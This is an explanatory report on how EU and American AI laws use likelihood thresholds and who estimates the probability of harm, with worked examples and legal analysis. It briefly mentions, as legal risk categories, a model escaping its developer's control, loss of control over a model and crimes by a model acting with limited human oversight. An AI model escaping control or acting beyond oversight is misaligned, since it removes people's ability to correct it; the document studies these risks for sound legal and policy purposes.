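# Likelihood thresholds in AI law and who is trusted to estimate them

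## What a likelihood trigger is

A likelihood trigger is a legal rule that takes effect only when the probability of harm reaches a stated level. Legislators use such rules to act before the harm happens, and AI law contains many of them. The EU's 2024 AI Act bans manipulative systems that cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely" to cause it. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists this as the last of four conditions for the ban. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, centers on a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or very large damage. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

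Neither law puts a number on the probability, but someone still has to judge it. The estimator is the person or body whose judgement has legal effect. It may be the company that builds the system (a "provider" in EU law, a "developer" in American law), an outside evaluator, a regulator or a court.

### One clause, taken apart

Suppose a law said, "No provider may release a system likely to cause serious injury." A company wants to release an assistant that answers questions about medicines. It expects 10 million users, each having 50 conversations a year, and its best estimate is that one conversation in 100 million will end with a user seriously injured by a wrong dose. Two honest lawyers who accept that figure can still disagree about whether the clause forbids the release, for several reasons.

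The two lawyers may disagree about what counts as the event. One counts only the users covered by the company's figure, those who take a wrong dose. The other also counts users who feel reassured and put off seeing a doctor, and children whose parents measure out a dose on the assistant's advice. The clause's wording allows both readings. In SB 53, California's legislators narrowed the event to three kinds of incident: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

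Population and period make the largest difference to the number. If the conversations are independent of one another, the company should expect five injuries a year, and its single estimate yields all of these probabilities:

| Counted over | Chance of at least one serious injury |
|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 in 100 million |
| One user for a year | 1 in 2 million |
| All users, first month | about 1 in 3 |
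| All users, first year | more than 99 in 100 |

The two lawyers can therefore agree on the facts while one calls injury very unlikely and the other calls it nearly certain. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates the problem with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is close to certain. Older safety rules avoid this problem by stating a unit with the number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, and the British nuclear regulator's limit of one in 10,000 per plant-year for the death of a member of the public.

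In a likelihood trigger, "likely" can mean more probable than not, or a chance large enough that a careful company would plan for it. Regulators have done little to settle such questions for AI. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly fixed an acceptable failure rate for high-risk systems.

SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. But it doesn't define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether a night in hospital counts, and the single-incident condition excludes a model that injures 60 people one at a time. The EU AI Act raises a further difficulty because it also protects fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues point out that money can measure property damage but is a poor unit for damage to free expression or democracy, and they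 suggest ranking such harms by seriousness instead of pricing them.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recounts how the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, in 1981, divided risk into scenario, likelihood and consequence. The AI Act's definition of risk combines the last two. A legal clause also needs a causal link. Suppose a user follows the assistant's advice after a pharmacist has failed to spot the error. One lawyer says the assistant caused the injury, and the other says it was one cause among several. California's drafters chose "materially contribute", and they excluded information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, chose a looser link. Its definition of an AI incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), covers any event where an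 AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. A clause also needs a baseline. People took wrong doses before the assistant existed, so a lawyer who counts only the additional injuries will reach a lower figure than one who counts them all.

The clause does not specify whether likelihood depends on what the company knew, what a careful company would have found out, or what any expert could have known. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's bans, reports that deciding whether a system is likely to distort people's behaviour requires an objective assessment of circumstances, knowledge and available information. The choice of standard affects how hard companies look for harms. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider who treats an unobserved harm as having zero probability gains by collecting less data, an example of what they call "risk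 hacking".

The estimate also depends on whether the lawyers judge the system as it stood on release day or as it stands after a year of use and several updates. *Recital 111*, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, says that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market. An estimate that was sensible in January can therefore be much too high or too low by June.

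The last element is the legal consequence, which here is a ban. One lawyer thinks the ban applies to the assistant as designed, while the other thinks the company may release it once safeguards are in place, so that only the remaining probability matters. The consequence also affects how people read the word "likely". A lawyer who thinks a one-in-a-hundred chance is enough reason to file a report may want a much higher chance before the law bans a product. SB 53's requirements are closer to reporting than to a ban. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, set their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and publish summaries of their assessments.

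### Frequency and degree of belief

The disagreement over wording reflects an older one about what a probability is. One view is that it is a frequency, the share of cases of some kind in which the event happens. This suits dosing errors, since there are millions of similar conversations to count. But the frequency depends on which kind of case is counted. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man's chance of living to 80, which differs according to whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from records of women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who grouped their patients differently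 could have given her another.

Observed frequencies can also leave the likelihood uncertain, even after thousands of tests. Suppose the company's only evidence was 10,000 test conversations without an injury. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with any rate from zero to about 3 in 10,000. The upper bound would mean 150,000 injuries a year over 500 million conversations. An estimator might use the upper bound out of caution or the lower bound to spare companies needless regulation.

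On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the classic way to measure it, which is to find the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If that price is 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if an event happens, the person gives the event a probability of 10%. People can hold such beliefs about events that happen only once, such as a particular election. Their probabilities must follow the rules of probability, or they will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But someone whose probabilities follow those rules can still be wildly wrong about the world.

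Unlike a wrong dose, a biological attack that kills thousands and in which an AI model gave essential help has never been recorded. A strict frequentist may therefore put its probability at zero, a figure on which no government could responsibly rely. A Bayesian, who treats probability as belief revised in the light of evidence, starts from a prior estimate and ends somewhere above zero. The mathematician Laplace proposed a formula with a prior built in, which puts the chance of another occurrence after N in a row at (N + 1)/(N + 2). If each year without an attack counts as one occurrence, the chance of an attack in the next year is 1 in 5 after three such years and 1 in 32 after thirty. These figures come almost entirely from the formula's assumption that every underlying rate was equally plausible beforehand, and they use no evidence about biology or AI. A probability for an event that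 has never happened is therefore a judgement, even when it is calculated with a formula.

Höltgen would draw this line less sharply. He argues that every probability, even for the roll of a casino die, comes from a method in which someone chooses which features of the situation to look at and how to turn them into a prediction. If he is right, catastrophe estimates are the same kind of thing as dosing estimates. They still differ in how quickly people can discover from experience that a method is bad, which matters a great deal for a legal rule.

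Even the belief reading does not cover some harms. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that one can assign probabilities only to events one can describe, and that nobody has yet imagined many of the possible harms from frontier models, the most capable general AI models. An estimator can put a figure on each scenario in a list, but must also judge how much to add for the scenarios missing from it, and there is no agreed way to do that.

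### Calibration

The basic test of probability estimates is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an estimator gives each of 100 events a 10% probability, about 10 should happen, though chance alone could easily put the count anywhere from 4 to 16. If 30 happen, the estimates were too low.

The events need not all have the same probability. In Höltgen's version, an estimator is calibrated over a set of events when the stated probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. If ten events are each given a 10% probability and another ten are each given 50%, about six should occur. Calibration therefore depends on how many events happen, not which ones. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster could say "10%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast would be little help in deciding which days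 to carry an umbrella.

Calibration has two limits that matter for law. A single estimate cannot show whether someone is calibrated, because neither outcome discredits a person who gave an event a 10% probability. And, as Höltgen stresses, a calibrated total is useful only when the events in the set matter equally. An estimator who is slightly too high on a thousand minor faults and far too low on one catastrophe can have an excellent overall record.

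### Rules that count something observable

Legislators can avoid probability by tying a duty to a countable quantity. In AI law this is usually training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). That places it among models with "systemic risk", whose providers have additional duties. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

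A company can know early whether it will meet such a threshold. Training takes considerable planning, and companies allocate the computing power in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of another passage from the AI Act's preamble. Providers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. In SB 53, California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that a company can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify.

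A count of operations measures danger only indirectly. Recital 111 describes compute as one of several approximations for a model's capabilities, and capabilities are only part of risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and advise against using it to decide whether a release may go ahead. Developers can also build a highly capable model without crossing the threshold, and *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do so: training a smaller model further, reusing components from existing models, expanding an existing model, and using much more computing power when the model answers questions instead of during training.

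Counts of training compute are also less reliable than they look. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the size of the model, and both have limitations. Companies supply the figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical means of checking them. An auditor with access to the data centre's logs could still correct a wrong figure, because the training left records, but could not look up the probability of an attack that has not happened.

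Legislators combine the two kinds of rule because each makes up for a weakness in the other. With a likelihood trigger alone, every small software company would have to estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe to learn whether the law applied to it. A compute threshold alone would catch large but harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. In SB 53, the numerical thresholds determine which companies the law covers, and the likelihood trigger determines which dangers they have to assess. The revenue test spares smaller firms the cost of compliance. A company's revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous its model is, and the legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller firms' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. The EU addresses the same gap by letting the Commission designate individual models that fall below the compute threshold but have equivalent capabilities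 or impact.

### Who can make the estimate

Developers know most about their own systems and hold the test results, but Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test a model or review the developer's assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes them as free from commercial entanglement, although they depend on developers for access. Regulators can demand information from several companies and compare the answers. Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a separate task from estimating the risk. Courts usually come last, when someone disputes an estimate or the harm has already occurred. A judge must then either accept another body's figure or judge the probability from the parties' evidence.

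## Where the EU AI Act turns on probability

Probability enters the EU's AI Act through its definition of risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. It does not explain how to combine them, and there are several competing methods. The definition has no legal consequence on its own, but it applies wherever "risk" appears later in the Act. A provider that has studied only the severity of a harm has therefore not fully assessed its risk.

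In most cases the provider makes the first estimate and a public authority can overrule it later. Each EU country has at least one market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale there. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI omnibus, widened the office's role in July 2026. The office now has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

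| Provision | Key words | First estimator | Who can overrule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and exploitation, Art. 5(1)(a) and (b) | "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm | Provider or user organisation | National authority or AI Office | 2 February 2025 |
| Sexual imagery, Art. 5(1a) | "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | Provider | National authority or AI Office | 2 December 2026 |
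| Exemption for listed systems, Art. 6(3) | no "significant risk of harm" | Provider | National authority or AI Office | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk management, Art. 9 | remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | Provider | National authority or AI Office | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Incident reports, Art. 73 | "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link | Provider | National authority or AI Office | 2 August 2026, on paper |
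| Systems presenting a risk, Art. 79 | "sufficient reason to consider" that a risk exists | National authority or AI Office | For national measures, the Commission, if it or another country objects | 2 August 2026 |
| Systemic risk from general-purpose models, Art. 55 | "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Provider | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |

### The bans

A provider has to consider the bans first, because no safeguard or paperwork makes a banned practice lawful. In the original 2024 wording, available in AGORA, Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, and pushes them into a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely to cause" it. Article 5(1)(b) applies the same likelihood test to systems that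 exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

A provider that meant no harm can still break the ban in Article 5(1)(a), because it covers systems that distort people's behaviour even if that was not their aim. Suppose a shopping assistant invents deadlines to hurry people into loans. If 2% of users take a loan they would otherwise have refused, and one in 20 of those falls into serious debt, the chance for any one user is 1 in 1,000, or a thousand people among a million users. The article mentions harm to a "group of persons" as well as to individuals, which gives a regulator some support for counting harm across all users.

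The Commission's guidelines on the bans list factors for deciding whether harm is significant, including its severity and scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, and whether it is reversible. These factors all concern how bad the harm is, and the guidelines give no percentage for how likely it must be. The provider has to judge that likelihood before release and, if it judges wrongly, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

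Legislators wrote a more testable trigger into the omnibus. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's purpose. A provider also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification.

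The word "reproducible" helps inspectors, who can repeat the same requests and count the results. The preamble to the omnibus describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent banned output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Providers must also plan for users who try to bypass the safeguards. If testers obtain a banned image in 3 of 1,000 attempts, a patient user can obtain one too, and the law sets no rate below which the safeguards count as sufficient. For organisations that use such a system, legislators included no likelihood test and banned only deliberate use to produce this output.

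### The exemption for listed systems

A system that isn't banned may still be high-risk, which means it is subject to duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* has the current list, which includes grading students, judging creditworthiness and ranking emergency calls. Legislators judged the risk of these uses themselves, a whole category at a time. Most AI systems face none of the Act's requirements. The European Commission estimated the share at 85% when it was preparing its proposal, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

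The provider of a listed system can still argue that its own product is harmless. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four conditions, any one of which brings the exemption into play. The provider must intend the system to do one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
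- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small the chance of harm.

The Act does not define "significant risk", although the European Parliament proposed a definition during the negotiations. That definition, recorded in the Digital Policy Alert database, combined the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the effects with how many people, or which groups, they could reach. It contained no number either, but it would have given providers and authorities the same factors to consider.

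Lawyers can read the exemption in two ways. Meeting one of the conditions may be enough, with no estimate of probability, or the provider may also have to show that the remaining risk is not significant. The wording supports the first reading, because the exemption "shall apply where any" of the conditions is met. That reading makes a claim to exemption easy to check, but it would also exempt a system that does a narrow task badly and often. The list of conditions also looks exhaustive. The Commission can add a condition if it finds "concrete and reliable evidence" of other harmless systems, and it would hardly need that power if providers could already rely on a low estimate of probability alone.

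All four conditions depend on what the provider intends. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers what the provider says in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials and statements, so its private intention does not settle the question. A use that the provider only foresees can therefore become an intended one. If a company knows that customers use its sorting tool to rank job applicants, and a salesperson offers ranking as a reason to buy it, ranking is part of the purpose. If the company says nothing about ranking, it can argue that this use is only foreseeable misuse, which the four conditions do not mention.

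For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, legislators mostly replaced probability estimates with facts about the product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (May 2026) start from the principle that only systems with significant risks are high-risk. The test is whether the AI is a product or a safety component of one, and whether that product needs assessment by an outside body. In the omnibus, legislators excluded components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends, but kept any whose failure "would endanger health and safety", so a manufacturer still has to work out what a failure would do.

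### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a small company licenses a model from someone else and uses it in software that reads CVs and copies each applicant's qualifications, employers and dates into a standard form. Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications", so the tool starts out as high-risk. To get the exemption, the company argues that copying details into a form is a narrow procedural task.

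The company should first check whether the tool does any profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. If the tool scores applicants or predicts who will do well, the company loses the exemption whatever the tool's error rate. A feature that only copies dates does not evaluate anyone. A feature that hides applicants with gaps in their employment would be much harder to defend, because it also influences who gets the job.

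The company may then need an estimate, in case the authority takes the stricter reading of Article 6(3). If the tool handles 200,000 CVs a year and leaves out a qualification in one of every 1,000, it produces 200 faulty forms. Some 20 applicants a year may then lose a fair chance at a job if recruiters compare the forms with the original CVs and catch nine errors in ten, or 200 if recruiters never open the originals. The Act gives no number at which this becomes significant. The company's case therefore depends on whether recruiters check the originals, and an instruction in the manual is weak evidence that they do.

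Under Article 6(4) the company must document its assessment before the tool goes on the market. The article prescribes no format. A file that would stand up to questions would include:

- the intended purpose, with copies of the advertising and sales material;
- the condition the company relies on, and why the tool meets it;
- the reasons why no feature amounts to profiling;
- the error rate, how the company measured it, and how often recruiters catch the errors.

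The company must also enter the tool in an EU database. In the omnibus, legislators kept this duty but deleted two entries from the form, including a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk. Outsiders can still see which condition a provider claims, but no longer its reasons.

Nobody approves the file in advance, but the national authority can ask for it. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, an authority with sufficient reason to think the tool is high-risk evaluates it against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the tool is high-risk, it orders the company to comply with the high-risk rules by a deadline. Article 80 provides for a fine if the company misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that the company misclassified the tool to avoid those rules.

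A company risks little by making an optimistic estimate. If it was honestly wrong and fixes the problem by the deadline, it pays no fine under Article 80, and an authority will rarely find proof that it was wrong on purpose. Rejected applicants can complain, but an applicant is unlikely to know that software dropped her nursing certificate. A national equality body can obtain the file through the market surveillance authority if it needs it for its work.

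Even if it lost the exemption, the company would certify its own tool, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that currently need an outside body to check them before sale.

### Foreseeable misuse and acceptable risk

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable" risks of the intended use, then estimate the risks that may emerge both from that use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A recruiter might misuse the CV tool, for example, by sorting applicants by how many boxes they filled in on the form. The provider can leave out risks that it could not reasonably reduce through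 design or better information for customers.

The provider then adds safeguards until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The wording doesn't specify who judges this, but the duty falls on the provider, so the provider judges first. Where the law requires an outside assessment, a certification company known as a notified body reviews that judgement, and the authorities can challenge it after release. None of them has a numerical threshold like those in aviation or nuclear safety.

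Article 9 does require providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but providers choose the thresholds themselves. The CV company might decide that its tool may omit a qualification in no more than one CV in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the tool meets this limit, the company would need to run about 3,000 representative CVs without an error. Setting the limit beforehand stops the company from adjusting it to fit the results, but the company can still choose a lenient one. The limit also covers only errors, so the company must judge separately how many of them will keep an applicant from getting a job.

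The article uses the word "likely" once, in requiring a provider to consider whether its system is likely to adversely affect children and other vulnerable groups. If it is, no extra duty follows automatically, but the finding should inform the judgement of what is acceptable.

### Reports after an incident

The Act's rules on incident reports apply after harm has happened, so the uncertainty is about its cause. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report the incident immediately after establishing a causal link with its system, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is normally due at the latest 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days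 for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

A hypothetical tool ranks emergency calls. Among callers given low priority, eight died in a typical year before the tool was introduced and ten died in the year after. If nothing else changed, the tool accounts for two of the ten deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 1 in 5. A court that required causation to be more probable than not would reject a family's claim if this were the only evidence. But a 1 in 5 chance could still count as a reasonable likelihood for reporting purposes. Either way, the provider must report a death as soon as it "suspects" a link, which is a lower threshold.

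The Act's definition of a serious incident covers malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Commission's draft guidance accordingly treats an indirect link between the AI system and the harm as enough, and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. But an event counts as a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so a provider that avoids investigating the cause can say it was never aware of one. The rules partly close this loophole by counting the reporting deadline from when the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, where that applies, and by accepting an incomplete first report.

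After reporting, the provider must investigate and assess the risk. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

### When the authority estimates first

Under Article 79, the market surveillance authority makes the first judgement, which reverses the usual order. It must evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition of "presenting a risk" comes from EU product law. A product presents a risk if it could cause harm "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose and foreseeable conditions of use. Applying this test requires a judgement about probability, severity and public tolerance.

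Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority's suspicion only opens the evaluation, and the consequences depend on whether the system breaks the Act's rules. If it does, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. Other countries' authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits. The measure stands unless one of them objects, in which case the Commission decides.

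A high-risk system can also comply with every rule and still be dangerous. In that case, Article 82 lets the authority demand further measures based on the risk alone.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The most capable general-purpose models have their own rules, which only the Commission enforces. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce such risks but does not set how likely a harm must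 be before the provider acts.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to work through these steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
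2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model, outside information and a risk model of how the harm could come about.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The result can be a label such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages and euros.
4. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has described and justified in its safety framework, leaving a safety margin.
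5. It goes ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or holds it back.

The acceptance criteria are normally tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. A tier might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Evaluators can test for that in a laboratory, which nobody can do for the yearly probability of an attack. Using tiers is sensible, but it means that a signatory can satisfy the Code without stating a probability as a number. The company itself makes much of the judgement about likelihood when it decides where each tier should begin.

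Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early and found nobody suitable, but then they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators supply evidence, and the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

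The Code divides risk management within a company among people in four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these roles. The people in them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating the roles matters because the manager who wants to release a model should not be the only person who checks a risk estimate that would delay it.

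A company can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, provided the Commission has found the Code adequate. Following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as the legislators noted in the omnibus, and the AI Office can still disagree with a particular estimate.

The scientific panel is a group of experts who must be independent of AI providers. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give facts and reasons. Reason to suspect is a low standard, and the consequence is correspondingly mild, since the Commission may then investigate but does not have to.

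In an investigation, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have had duties since August 2025, but the rules became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

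### What the omnibus postponed

The omnibus delayed the main high-risk rules, including the Article 6(3) exemption and all of Article 9. For the uses listed in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule.

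Articles 73, 79 and 80 have applied since 2 August 2026 because the chapter that contains them was not postponed. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Providers therefore have a strong argument that they owe no reports under Article 73 before December 2027. Authorities can already use Article 79, which covers all AI systems, but they can assess a system only under the rules now in force, chiefly the bans and the transparency duties.

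The delay also gives the CV company an alternative to the exemption. Most of the duties don't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The legislators explained in the preamble that one lawfully sold unit is enough to qualify. If the company sells its first copy in the EU in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can keep selling the tool without claiming Article 6(3), even if the tool ranks applicants. The exception is a version intended for public authorities, which would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stayed the same. Few software companies leave a design unchanged for long, so any dispute is likely to be about which update counts as a significant change.

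## Where American state laws turn on probability

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models based on a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe. The developer estimates the risk, publishes a summary and reports certain incidents. None of the three laws lets an authority take a model off the market because of its risk, as the European Commission can. Colorado's law addressed discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and in 2026 legislators repealed the probability test they had adopted two years earlier.

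### California's SB 53

Suppose a large developer is about to release a frontier model. Its staff estimate a 1 in 100 chance of a biological attack with more than 50 casualties in the next year and, if one happens, a 1 in 10 chance that the attackers had expert-level help from the model. The chance of both is 1 in 1,000, and the developer must decide whether that is a "foreseeable and material risk".

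The risk is foreseeable, because the staff have foreseen it. The word "foreseeable" matters more for dangers that nobody at the company has thought of, and the legislators did not specify whose foresight counts. They also did not define "material". If it refers only to probability, 1 in 1,000 may seem too small. If it refers to probability and severity together, a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 50 casualties is hard to call immaterial. Almost any credible scenario would then qualify, since the definition already excludes small harms.

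The words "materially contribute" can lower the estimate, because attackers might use the model only to translate messages or book travel. If 3 in 10 groups of attackers would use the model for something, but only 1 in 10 would get help that made a real difference, the estimate falls from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The full text in AGORA also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the developer can leave lawful military use out of its estimate. Damage to intangible property counts towards the $1 billion, but a fall in the value of shares does not.

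The definition takes effect mainly through the large developer's own framework, which sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The word "could" adds a second layer of possibility, so a developer should start its assessment well before it thinks a catastrophe is likely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. A developer might set its threshold as a probability, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, or as a tier of capability, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice normally do.

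A large developer must comply with its own framework, so whatever it chooses binds it. If the framework promises to hold back any model whose risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year, releasing one with a risk of 1 in 1,000 breaks the law, although the statute contains no such number. A developer that promised only to "consider" the risk could release the same model lawfully, so the law rewards vague promises. The main check is that anyone can read the framework, and the developer must publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

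A large developer has to publish or send four things:

- the framework, which it must publish on its website and review at least once a year;
- a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than the release, summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, which goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's emergency agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies;
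- reports of critical safety incidents, which also go to the Office of Emergency Services.

None of these has to contain a probability. The developer in the example could publish "1 in 1,000 a year", "low" or "below our threshold", and each would count as a result. It can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided it describes the reason and keeps the full version for five years. The summaries about internal use are confidential. The office must review developers' incident reports but doesn't have to review the risk summaries, so a poor estimate could go unchallenged.

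### The bans on "unreasonable risk"

Legislators in both California and New York started with stricter bills. The California Legislature acted first, passing Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024. It covered "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by a model acting with limited oversight, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The drafters put no number on "mass casualties".

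Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not have released the model if an "unreasonable risk" remained. A model can be capable of helping with a weapon and still pose little risk if its safeguards work or nobody is likely to use it that way.

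Lawyers usually decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the chance and size of the harm against the burden of avoiding it, so no single probability makes a risk unreasonable. If a $2 million filter would cut the developer's 1 in 1,000 risk to 1 in 10,000, releasing the model without it would be hard to defend. If the developer has already used every safeguard it knows of, and the model speeds up vaccine research, a court might accept the same 1 in 1,000 risk.

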